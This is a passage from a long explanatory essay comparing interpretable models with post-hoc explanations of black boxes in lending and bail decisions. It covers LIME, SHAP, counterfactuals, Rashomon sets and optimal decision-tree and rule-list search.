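Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a similar effect in hiring. Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after some places in America banned employers from asking applicants about criminal records. One interpretation is that employers used race as a substitute for the missing information.

### From the theorem to real data

Unlike the lender in the example, a real lender has to estimate the true repayment rates. Suppose it has records of only 20 past borrowers from D with low debt and a clean payment history. Even if their true repayment rate is 90%, there is a 13% chance that 16 or fewer of them repaid. Their observed rate would then be at most 80%, below the 82% average for low-debt applicants, and the lender would see no reason to move such people up. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are over a million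 combinations, most of which would have no past borrowers.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that analysts often simplify models because a simpler model can predict new cases better even when it fits old data worse. They prove that a better rule exists, but not that a lender could find it from noisy loan records, the kind of data Rudin has in mind.

The assumption about disadvantage matters too. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a counterexample where group A has a higher average value than group D, 0.182 against 0.174, but D does better both among applicants who have the more important quality and among those who lack it. In that case they find a simple rule that cannot be improved, and using group membership helps D.

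The improved loan rule would also be controversial, because it treats people with identical records differently. D applicants in the top row are certain to get one of the 60 loans, while A applicants in the same row have an even chance. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see this as a remedy for the harm that simplification does to D. They point out that the groups could be defined by region, which decision-makers often consider already, but they recognise that the law sometimes prohibits using group membership.

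Finally, a more complex rule need not be a black box. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear models, which can give every combination of facts its own score. The improved loan rule takes only three lines: first, D applicants with low debt and a clean record; next, everyone else with low debt; last, all the others. A loan officer could read it in seconds, even though it does not count as simple under their definition, because no fixed set of facts picks out the people in the second line.

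## The case for explaining black boxes after training

Supporters of post-hoc explanation want to keep the most accurate model, but unlike defenders of tested black boxes, they do not think good test results are enough. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell forum messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It was right on 94% of the test messages but on only 57% of web pages about the same subjects. Explanations of single predictions showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. The test messages came from the same collection, so the test could not expose the fault.

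### How LIME fits a small model around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in the same paper. To explain the loan refusal, LIME makes thousands of variants of the applicant's file by randomly changing her income, debt and other facts. It runs every variant through the 300 boosted trees and records the predicted risk. It gives a high weight to variants much like her file and a weight close to zero to very different ones. It then fits a linear model with only a few variables to these predictions, and its coefficients are the explanation.

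If f is the black box, g the linear model and π(z) the weight of variant z, LIME fits g by minimising the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the variants, with a limit on the number of variables in g.

The explanation only describes how the trees behave for applicants similar to this one. Debt could matter a lot for her and hardly at all for someone with twenty years of credit history. Even for applicants like her, a straight-line model may fit the trees badly, though LIME can measure the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten words to classify a product review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words.

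### How SHAP divides a prediction among variables

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. In SHAP, the players are the model's input variables, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction for the applicant and the average prediction.

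Suppose a model uses only debt and length of credit history, and its average prediction is a 14% risk of default. If we know only that the applicant's debt is high, the average prediction is 22%. If we know only that her history is short, it is 18%. With both facts, the model predicts 30%. The credit each variable gets depends on which fact we learn first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

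| Order | Points added by debt | Points added by short history |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 22 − 14 = 8 | 30 − 22 = 8 |
| History first | 30 − 18 = 12 | 18 − 14 = 4 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 10 | 6 |

The contributions, 14 + 10 + 6, add up to the prediction of 30. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only division that satisfies three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing variable must contribute zero, and a variable's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the variable matters at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three.

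The chart doesn't show how the two facts work together. Alone, her debt adds 8 points and her history adds 4, but together they add 16, and SHAP splits the extra 4 equally between them. A model that added 10 points for her debt and 6 for her history, regardless of the other, would produce the same chart.

With 20 variables there are over a million combinations. KernelSHAP, which works on any model, estimates SHAP values from a sample of them, while TreeSHAP calculates the values exactly for boosted trees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore describes tabular models as SHAP's strongest fit, but warns that the result depends on how "not knowing" a variable is defined.

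A model that uses only debt might predict 30% for applicants with high debt and 10% for those with low debt. Half of all applicants have high debt, so the average prediction is 20%. Among applicants with short histories, 80% have high debt, so their average is 26%. For someone with high debt and a short history, SHAP divides the 10-point difference between the 30% prediction and the 20% average among the inputs. One version of SHAP fills in unknown debt from all applicants and gives debt all 10 points. Another fills it in from applicants with equally short histories and gives debt 7 points and history 3, although the model never uses history. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends the first version as the default.

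SHAP can also give no credit to the variable that determines the prediction, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs examples of this. For example, a model might output 1 whenever A is "yes". When A is "no", it outputs 2 if B is "yes" and −2 if B is "no". If all four combinations are equally common and both answers are "yes", learning A first raises the expected output by 0.5, and learning it after B lowers the expected output by 0.5. These changes average to 0, so A's SHAP value is 0 while B's is 0.5, even though A alone fixes the output at 1. The model is contrived, and the example doesn't show how often this happens with real loan models.

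### Counterfactuals and what an applicant needs

A refused loan applicant may want to understand the decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that a statement such as "you would have been approved with $1,000 less debt" helps with all three. A description of a large neural network's workings would be of little use to her, because the network can have over ten million parameters and people can hold only about seven items in mind. Such a counterfactual also lets the lender keep its formula secret, which made the idea attractive in the debate over a legal right to explanation.

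A computer finds a counterfactual explanation by searching for the smallest change to the file that moves the prediction to the desired value. Dollars of debt and years of credit have different scales, so Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the typical spread of that variable. They tried several measures of distance on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance test and race. Without rescaling, the suggested change for one student included an earlier grade average of −1.6. With rescaling, the suggestions became sensible and usually changed only the test score. For both black students among the five examples, however, the change needed to reach an average prediction included being white, which revealed that the network used race.

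A counterfactual is exact for the file it explains, but Rudin later objected that the easiest change differs between people. Wachter and colleagues had already suggested giving each person several counterfactuals, because the smallest change is not always the most helpful. That partly answers her objection, but each counterfactual still assumes that nothing else changes. An applicant who works longer hours to pay off her debt also raises her income, and the lender may have replaced the model by the time she reapplies. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) adds that counterfactuals are less useful to developers, who need to know how to correct the model.

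The argument about memory is a convincing objection to publishing a neural network's parameters, but it does not apply to the four-line rule list, which the applicant can easily keep in mind.

### A racist model with innocent explanations

A dishonest lender can exploit the artificial files that LIME and KernelSHAP create. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (*Fooling LIME and SHAP*, 2019) noticed that these files look different from real ones, because random changes produce unusual combinations of facts. They built a classifier for the Broward County data that labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everybody else low-risk. They then trained a second program to recognise artificial files and combined the two. The combined model applied the racist rule to real defendants but used a made-up variable unrelated to race when it was given an artificial file.

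LIME ranked the made-up variable first for every defendant in the test data. SHAP was harder to fool. The attack removed race from first place in SHAP's ranking for 84% of defendants, and for only 67% when the model used two made-up variables. The model designed to fool SHAP also followed the racist rule less consistently, for 91% of real defendants compared with 100% for the version designed to fool LIME. Slack and colleagues got broadly similar results on German loan records and American crime statistics.

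The attack requires a model owner who intends to deceive, so it doesn't show that LIME misdescribes an honest lender's model. An auditor could also defeat it by comparing the model's results for real black and white defendants. But a regulator cannot accept the owner's LIME or SHAP chart as proof that a model ignores race, even if the chart shows no use of race. Researchers were still looking for a defence in 2025 (*SHLIME*).

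### The disagreement problem

Honest lenders have to deal with explanation methods that contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often encountered such contradictions. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

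Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, using four datasets. Gradients measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. For a neural network trained on seven variables from the Broward data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that variables near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more when there were more variables. On photographs, though, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely.

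The paper also reports that 12 of the 14 practitioners who answered (86%) settled such disagreements arbitrarily or did not know how to settle them. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and the other two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

Some of the disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. A gradient gives the effect of one more dollar of debt, while SHAP gives the effect of having this applicant's debt instead of a typical amount. In a linear model, an applicant with average debt gets a SHAP value of zero for debt, however large the gradient, and both numbers are correct. But an applicant who receives a single chart is unlikely to know this, and a lender could pick whichever method makes the refusal look most reasonable. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods disagree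 less, although two methods can agree and both misrepresent the model.

### How current methods perform

It is hard to test an explanation of a black box because nobody knows the correct explanation. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* by testing explanation methods on an interpretable model. They trained an EBM on an American health survey of 442,067 people to predict who had had a heart attack, and read each variable's true importance from the model's curves. They then ran the explanation methods on the model as if it were a black box. After 25 samples, KernelSHAP's ranking had a correlation of 0.724 with the true one, equivalent to putting about 86% of pairs of variables in the right order. After 500 samples, the correlation was 0.870, equivalent to about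 93% of pairs. LIME never ordered more than about 81% of pairs correctly, and its ten most important variables included only about six of the true ten.

They also ran TreeSHAP on boosted trees and compared the result with the EBM's ranking. About 94% of pairs matched, and some of the remaining difference may be real, because the two models may use the variables differently. These figures concern importance across the whole survey, so an explanation for one person could be better or worse.

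Explanations can also depend on how the lender stores its data. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) replaced exact ages with age bands while keeping the classifier fixed. At most 5.8% of people got a different predicted class, but 45% to 94%, depending on the set-up, kept the same class and had a large change in their SHAP contributions. A refused applicant could therefore get different reasons for the same refusal because the lender changed how it stored age. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel repeated the same explanation.

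Switching models can have a similar effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models of different types can make the same predictions but get different SHAP contributions. The models may reach the same answer in different ways, so the difference isn't necessarily an error in SHAP. Two equally accurate rule lists could also reject the same person under different rules.

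Even a faithful explanation may not improve decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review 3,735 cases with either no explanation or one of eight versions of SHAP. No version made the reviewers more accurate, but the explanations made them more confident. This gives reason to doubt that a chart will help a loan officer notice a model's mistakes. The experiment did not test whether reading an interpretable model directly would have helped more.

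### Explanations as a tool for developers

The evidence is better when developers use explanations to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, although there was no control group and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway.

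An explanation doesn't have to be perfectly faithful to help a developer debug a model. If it leads her to suspect that the model relies on snow, she can test the model on photographs of huskies in snow. If the explanation was wrong, she has lost only a few hours.

Explanations of a black box can help build an interpretable model. In the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used health records of 220,341 Scottish patients aged 50 or over to predict falls and related injuries within a year. They wanted to use a Cox model, a standard medical method in which each variable multiplies the risk by a fixed factor. They first trained a random survival forest, a black box made of many trees that predict the time until an event, and used SHAP to see which variables it relied on and how. Based on the results, they dropped 15 of 59 variables from the Cox model, used curves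 for age, frailty, body mass index and local deprivation, and let the effect of age depend on conditions such as stroke and osteoporosis.

The revised Cox model had a C-index of 0.719, against 0.715 for the original. The C-index, the counterpart of AUC for the time until an event, is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly, so the revised model ranked about four more pairs correctly in every thousand. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.001 to 0.007, so the gain is probably real, but it is too small to matter much to a doctor. Such a small gain suggests that the original model already captured nearly everything that could be found in the forest with SHAP.

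SHAP was more useful when the researchers started with all 409 available variables. The main benefit was a much smaller model, with 129 fitted parameters instead of 423. The C-index also rose slightly, from 0.713 to 0.722, and the predicted risks became better calibrated.

### Whether an approximation can justify a decision

Rudin could accept the falls study, since she allows black boxes as a step in exploring data. She objects that most "explanations" are summaries of a model's predictions and should be called that. A summary was enough for Yan and Tsaftaris because they could test its suggestions on patients they had set aside, and the doctor gets a readable model.

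The refused applicant has no such test. If her chart overstates the role of debt, she may spend a year paying it off and be refused again. Rudin therefore wants the lender to use an interpretable model, which would show the actual reason for the refusal. Defenders of post-hoc explanation can answer that a counterfactual explanation is exact for her file and gives her something to act on, which may be all she wants.

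But she can know how to get a different answer without knowing whether the refusal was justified. With the four-line list, she can challenge the rule, for example by arguing that a debt limit of 45% is too strict for people with secure jobs. A lender that uses boosted trees has no such rule to defend and can only cite how well the model predicts across all its applicants. That reply is much weaker if a rule list would have predicted just as well.

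## Whether a simple and accurate model should be expected to exist

A lender can search for a rule list that predicts as well as its boosted trees, but the search takes time and may fail. Researchers have therefore tried to work out in advance when an accurate simple model is likely to exist.

Rudin's argument for expecting a simple and accurate model starts from two claims that the statistician Leo Breiman made in 2001. The first was that a dataset usually allows many different models with about the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The second, which he called the Occam dilemma, was that accuracy generally requires complexity. Rudin argues that the first claim undermines the second, because if a great many different models predict loan defaults equally well, some of them are probably simple.

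Breiman heard a similar objection at the time. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO, commented that all his models with 27 to 36 variables did equally well on test data. His additive scorecard did slightly better than a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception. Hoadley's experience came from one company's data, so it could not show which of them was right in general.

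### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and let L(f) be the error of model f on the training data. If f* is the model in F with the lowest error, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ},

where θ is a small margin that the analyst chooses. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set, |R(F, θ)| / |F|. (For models with continuous weights, volumes replace the counts.)

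Suppose a lender considers 50,000 possible decision trees, and the best one misclassifies 20% of past applicants. If θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 21%. If there are 500 such trees, the Rashomon ratio is 1%.

Models in the set can work very differently. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared several models that predicted loan defaults about equally well on data from FICO. Scrambling one variable, an external estimate of the borrower's risk, increased prediction loss by 18% for a boosted-tree model but only 1% for an additive model.

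### The packing argument

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give conditions under which a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. They consider a complex class, such as deep trees, that contains a simple class, such as trees with at most eight end points. One condition is that every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ, where distance is how much two models' predictions differ.

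The Rashomon set contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls of radius δ that fit inside it. The centre of each ball is a good complex model with a simple model within δ of it, so each ball contains a simple model. Because the balls do not overlap, these simple models are all different. If ten balls fit, there are at least ten simple models whose error is within θ of that of the best complex one.

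The argument also requires the loss to be smooth, meaning that the losses of two models differ by at most K times the distance between the models. Without smoothness, a simple model could predict almost the same as a good complex one and still have a much higher loss. Smoothness also ensures that a ball of radius θ/K around the best model fits inside the Rashomon set, so a close enough approximation guarantees a good simple model even when the set is small. A larger set can hold bigger balls, so a rougher approximation is enough.

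A second version of the argument treats the simple class as a random sample from the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for a 99% chance that the best simple model's training error will be close to the lowest true error in the complex class. If only 0.1% are good, the sample has to contain 5,156 models. Semenova and her co-authors admit that nobody picks a simple class at random, but think that simple models may be spread through a complex class in a similar way to a random sample.

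Whether to expect a simple and accurate model depends largely on whether simple models are close to all the good complex ones. Rudin and her co-authors think this is reasonable for trees, because any set of boosted trees is equivalent to one deeper tree, and shallow trees can approximate deeper ones. But a close approximation can require a large model when there are many variables. Semenova and colleagues list a result for models that divide the data into N fixed cells and make one prediction per cell. The upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of variables. Halving that bound takes twice as many cells with one variable, but 2^10 = 1,024 times as many with ten.

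The guarantee gives a sufficient number of cells, but a real loan dataset may need far fewer because default depends mainly on two or three variables. In that case, an accurate simple model exists largely because the underlying pattern is simple, and less because there are many good models.

Analysts usually cannot check these conditions, but Semenova and her co-authors suggest looking for indirect evidence by comparing several very different methods. If the methods do about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth looking for an interpretable model.

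### From noise to simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that Rashomon ratios are often large for data about people because the outcomes are noisy. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime depends partly on chance events such as finding a job.

Their explanation has four steps. First, noise increases the variance of a model's loss. Second, this higher variance makes training error a poorer guide to error on new cases. They prove a bound on the difference between the two errors that grows with √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance of the loss and n is the number of records. Third, an analyst who checks models on held-back data notices the difference and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. Fourth, the simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, because the number of possible trees increases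 much faster with depth than the number of good ones. By the packing argument, an even simpler model may then do about as well.

Suppose two loan models are wrong about 10% and 12% of applicants, and random noise then flips 20% of the outcomes. The first model was right about 90% of applicants and is now wrong about a fifth of them, or 18% of all applicants. It is still wrong about four-fifths of the other 10%, or 8% of all applicants, so its error rises to 26%. In general, flipping a share ρ of the outcomes changes an error of L to (1 − 2ρ)L + ρ, so the second model's error rises to 0.6 × 12% + 20% = 27.2%.

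The gap between the models has shrunk from 2 percentage points to 1.2. If the first model is the best in its class and θ is 1.5 points, the second model was outside the Rashomon set before the flips and is inside it afterwards. The variance of the first model's loss, L(1 − L), has risen from 0.09 to 0.192. In a test on 1,000 applicants, its measured error would typically be off by about 0.9 points before the flips and 1.4 points after.

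Semenova and colleagues tested the steps on real data. On four datasets, the tree depth that performed best on held-back data fell as they added noise. On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as trees grew from depth 1 to depth 7, or as linear models grew from one variable to four. They also flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and found that the number of good trees of a fixed depth rose, on average, with the noise. This experiment is the most direct evidence that noise creates more good models, because the class of trees stayed the same. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets still rests mostly on experiments.

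### When interpretability costs accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has marked some models in a class as interpretable, and ask what happens if the analyst must choose among those. They split the error of a trained model into two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error.

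Approximation error is the lowest true error that any model in the class can achieve. Estimation error is the extra error from having limited data and possibly picking the wrong model. Restricting the class cannot reduce approximation error, since it only removes options, but it can reduce estimation error by leaving fewer ways to overfit.

Suppose the best complex model has a true error of 20% and the best interpretable one 21%. Fitting to 1,000 past loans adds 4 percentage points of error for the complex class and 1.5 for the interpretable one, and both amounts shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of loans.

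| Past loans | Complex class | Interpretable class |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 + 4 = 24% | 21 + 1.5 = 22.5% |
| 6,250 | 20 + 1.6 = 21.6% | 21 + 0.6 = 21.6% |
| 100,000 | 20 + 0.4 = 20.4% | 21 + 0.15 = 21.15% |

In this example, requiring an interpretable model improves a small lender's predictions but worsens a large bank's. Both use the same classes of model on the same kind of applicant, so people who report a trade-off and people who deny one may each be describing their own data correctly. If the best interpretable model could also reach 20%, even the large bank would lose nothing by requiring one. Dziugaite and colleagues place the Rashomon results among the cases where the loss in approximation is small compared with the gain in estimation.

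A good interpretable model can exist and still be very hard to find. For example, a rule might refuse any applicant who meets every condition on at least one of three lists. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can always learn a rule of this form from examples, even when one fits perfectly. A fast method exists if the analyst accepts a different form, a long list of conditions that must all be met, each by satisfying at least one of three alternatives. But with 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are (2 × 20)³ = 64,000 possible conditions for that list, and few people could follow the resulting rule.

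### How much the noise argument proves

The table shows a limit to the argument from noise. Noise makes overfitting worse for a given number of records, but adding records reduces it. If the complex class has some limit on its flexibility, its error falls to the lowest it can reach once there are enough records. If that is below the lowest error of the interpretable class, the interpretable model will then be less accurate.

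More data also makes small differences between finished models easier to detect. Suppose the two loan models in the earlier example disagree on 6% of applicants, with the better model correct on 4% and the other on the remaining 2%. For the measured gap to be about twice its standard error, the lender must test the models on roughly 600 applicants before the flips, or 1,660 after them. A bank with a million loans would easily detect the difference in either case, but it would still have to decide whether 12 fewer mistakes per 1,000 applicants justify a black box.

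The source of the noise also matters. If the outcomes themselves are random, the gap of 1.2 points is the real difference between the models. But if the noise comes from clerks recording a fifth of the outcomes wrongly, one model is still 2 points better at predicting what borrowers actually do, and the errors shrink the measured gap to 1.2.

In the third step, "simpler" does not necessarily mean interpretable. Semenova and her co-authors found that the best number of trees in a boosted model also falls as noise increases, but a lender that goes from 300 trees to 100 still has a black box. Getting from there to a four-line rule list requires the approximation assumption again.

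A large Rashomon ratio also does not show that a class is accurate, because the ratio compares each model only with the best one in its own class. For example, decision trees with a single split may have a high ratio even if they all predict badly. The theory gives the analyst reason to expect a small accuracy gap between simpler and more complex classes on noisy tabular data, but to show that a simpler class is good enough, the analyst has to measure the gap in the third step by comparing the classes on held-out data.

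### Tasks with nearly certain labels

The first step of the four-step argument fails when the inputs determine the answer, as in Rudin's example of the chair in a photograph. Rudin and her co-authors note that if a complicated function determines the labels exactly, the Rashomon set can be extremely small, and a simple model that misses part of the function makes mistakes that a complex one can avoid.

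The complex class may also need less data on such tasks. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that when a class contains a model with almost no error, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of records. With 100 times as many records, the estimation error then falls to a hundredth instead of a tenth, and the simple class soon loses its advantage.

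Data with little noise can also have a large Rashomon set when the classes are far apart. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, are an example. They have almost no noise, and nearly every method classifies them well.

How noisy a problem is also depends on what the lender records. Two applicants may have the same income and debt, but one may be about to lose their job. If the lender also records their bank transactions, some of what looked like chance may become predictable, and a more complex model may then gain an advantage.

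A black box gives the same output every time it receives the same file, so a post-hoc explanation is fitted to labels without noise. Rudin and colleagues conclude that approximating a black box with a simple model will generally involve a trade-off between simplicity and fidelity, even when a simple model fitted directly to the real outcomes would be just as accurate as the black box. A rule list that copies the lender's 300 trees badly could therefore still predict defaults as well as they do.

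### Whether the trade-off is a conflict of values

*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) defines a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as the case where no interpretable model is in the Rashomon set, the set of models with nearly the best accuracy. Even then, Fazelpour argues, it does not follow that a hospital or court must sacrifice good decisions to get interpretability.

A model may accurately predict the wrong thing. Fazelpour cites a health care model that used spending as a stand-in for medical need, which was especially misleading for Black patients. Slightly more accurate predictions of spending may do little to help a hospital find its sickest patients.

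Fazelpour also argues that a model's accuracy alone is the wrong measure when a person makes the final decision. A doctor who understands a slightly less accurate model may know when to overrule it, and so may make fewer mistakes with it than with a more accurate black box. An update can also make a model more accurate overall but introduce errors in cases where its users had learned to trust it. He uses these points against London's view that accuracy should come first in medicine. An interpretable model could therefore lead to better decisions despite its lower accuracy, but a hospital would need a trial with its own doctors to know whether it does.

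In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz say they know of no proof that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, whereas mathematicians have proved that certain definitions of fairness conflict. A general proof seems unlikely, since Dziugaite and her co-authors show that restricting the choice to interpretable models can raise, lower or hardly change the error.

Grote and Buchholz consider a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability genuine only if nobody can have both and the choice between them is hard. They think analysts can often remove one of these conditions without making a moral judgement. They accept Rudin's solution of finding a model with both properties when the data are structured and the variables meaningful, but object that machine learning is often most useful on unstructured data. For such data, they suggest building expert knowledge into a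 neural network. In other cases the choice is easy. Scientists who use AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins mainly want accurate predictions that they can check in the laboratory, so they have good reason to choose the most accurate model.

A judge cannot check a bail prediction in the same way, because a defendant who stays in jail has no chance to show that the prediction was wrong. If a black box were more accurate than every interpretable bail model, the court would have to decide how many extra errors to accept for a rule that defendants can read and challenge. Grote and Buchholz allow that some cases may have no purely technical solution, and this would be one of them.

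## How the best small decision trees and rule lists are found

A court can say that a black box beats every interpretable bail model only if someone has searched the interpretable models properly. For decades, most analysts built decision trees with fast programs that try only a tiny share of the possible trees. If such a program returns a poor tree, there may be no accurate small tree for that data, or the program may have missed one.

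### Why choosing one question at a time can fail

CART, the best known of these programs, is greedy, meaning it picks the best question at each step and never revises that choice. It starts with all the training records, tries every yes-or-no question, such as "is debt above 45% of income?", and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed in outcome. The usual measure of mixing is Gini impurity, 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of defaulters in a group. A group with only one outcome scores 0 and an evenly mixed group scores 0.5. CART then repeats this within each group until it reaches a size limit or everyone in the group has the same outcome. Each final group, called a leaf, predicts its most common outcome.

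Suppose a lender has 400 past borrowers, and a borrower defaults if exactly one of two facts, A and B, is true. Each of the four combinations of A and B has 100 borrowers. A third fact, C, is almost useless for predicting default. It is true for 55% of the borrowers in each combination where everyone defaulted, and for 45% in each combination where everyone repaid.

| First question | Defaulters among "yes" | Defaulters among "no" | Average impurity |
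|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.5 |
| B | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.5 |
| C | 110 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.495 |

CART splits on C first. Splitting on A or B next doesn't help, because 55% of the borrowers with C defaulted whether or not A is true, and the same holds for B. With two levels of splits, the greedy tree classifies 220 of the 400 borrowers correctly. A tree that splits on A and then B classifies all 400 correctly with four leaves. With a third level, CART could split on A and B below C and also make no errors, but it would need eight leaves.

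*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any depth limit there are data on which a greedy tree is right barely half the time, while a tree found by a better search is almost always right. The gap is rarely that large on real data. The paper cites earlier comparisons in which the best tree beat the greedy one by 1 to 2 percentage points on average, and by as much as 10 on some datasets. Greedy trees can also be needlessly large. On Monk 2, a standard test problem, Rudin and colleagues show a CART tree with 16 leaves and an optimal one with nine.

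### Ruling out trees without building them

To call a tree "best", an analyst needs a single number that covers both accuracy and size. The usual choice is

objective = share of training records misclassified + λ × number of leaves,

where a lower value is better and λ is the price of a leaf. For rule lists, the number of rules replaces the number of leaves. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least 1% of the training records to be worth having.

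There are too many possible trees to calculate this number for each one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10^18 trees with four levels of questions and only 20 yes-or-no variables. A computer that checked a million trees a second would need more than 260,000 years to check them all.

Branch and bound avoids most of this work. The program divides the possible models into families, such as all trees that start with the same question, and calculates the lowest objective that any member of a family could reach. If this bound is no lower than the objective of the best model found so far, the program drops the whole family.

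One such bound rules out splitting leaves that make few errors. With 1,000 records and a λ of 0.01, an extra leaf adds as much to the objective as 10 errors. Splitting a leaf adds at least one leaf, so the split must correct at least 10 errors to avoid raising the objective. If a leaf makes seven errors, even a perfect split would subtract only 0.007 from the objective while adding at least 0.01. The program therefore skips every tree that splits a leaf with fewer than 10 errors.

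### CORELS: rule lists

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced CORELS, the program that produced the Broward County rule list. CORELS starts with an empty list and adds one condition at a time from a prepared set, which includes conditions such as "male and aged 18 to 20". Each rule predicts the most common outcome among the people it applies to.

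No later rule can correct an error made by an earlier one. CORELS therefore takes the share of all records that the opening rules misclassify, plus λ for each of those rules, as its main lower bound on the objective of any list that starts with them. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 22% of the records, for an objective of 0.25. If two opening rules already misclassify 24% of all records, every list that starts with them scores at least 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26, so CORELS drops them all. If the two rules misclassify 22.5%, their bound is 0.245, which is below 0.25, but a third rule would raise it to at least 0.255. CORELS then checks the two-rule list itself and ignores all longer versions.

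Other bounds shorten the search further. In the best list, every rule must apply to at least 10 of the 1,000 people, because deleting a rule that applied to fewer would lower the penalty for length by more than it could raise the error. Three opening conditions can come in six orders, but all six leave the same people for the later rules, so CORELS keeps only the most accurate order. Angelino and colleagues report that they could not solve most problems of a reasonable size without this step.

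When no families remain, CORELS has proved that no list made from these conditions has a lower objective. On datasets with thousands of records and hundreds of candidate rules, it generally found the best list within seconds and took about 10 minutes to complete the proof. An analyst who stops it after a minute may well have the best list but cannot be sure.

The proof of optimality is useful even when the best rule list predicts badly, because the analyst then knows that a better search would not help and can try better variables or another kind of model.

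### GOSDT: trees

Trees are harder to search than rule lists because every question creates two groups, each of which needs its own tree. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduced GOSDT, which treats each group as a separate subproblem and stores the results.

The best tree for a group depends only on which records are in it. Splitting on debt and then on late payments produces the same group of indebted late payers as splitting in the opposite order, so GOSDT finds the best tree for that group only once. It identifies the group by a bit vector, a string with a 1 for every record in the group and a 0 for every other record. A computer can find the records that meet two conditions by combining two bit vectors and counting the ones, 64 records at a time, which takes only 16 steps for 1,000 records.

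GOSDT keeps two bounds for each group. The upper bound is λ plus the errors made if the group becomes a single leaf. The lower bound is λ plus the errors that no tree can avoid. If eight applicants have identical records and three of them defaulted, any tree must give all eight the same prediction and will get at least three wrong.

By comparing bounds, GOSDT can reject a question before solving the groups below it. Suppose every tree that starts with debt has a loss of at least 0.12, while the best tree that starts with late payments has a loss of at most 0.11. GOSDT can then drop debt as the first question. As it solves smaller groups, it updates the bounds of the larger groups that contain them. The tree is optimal once the two bounds for the full dataset meet. If the analyst stops GOSDT early, it reports the remaining gap, whereas CART doesn't show how much better a tree could be.

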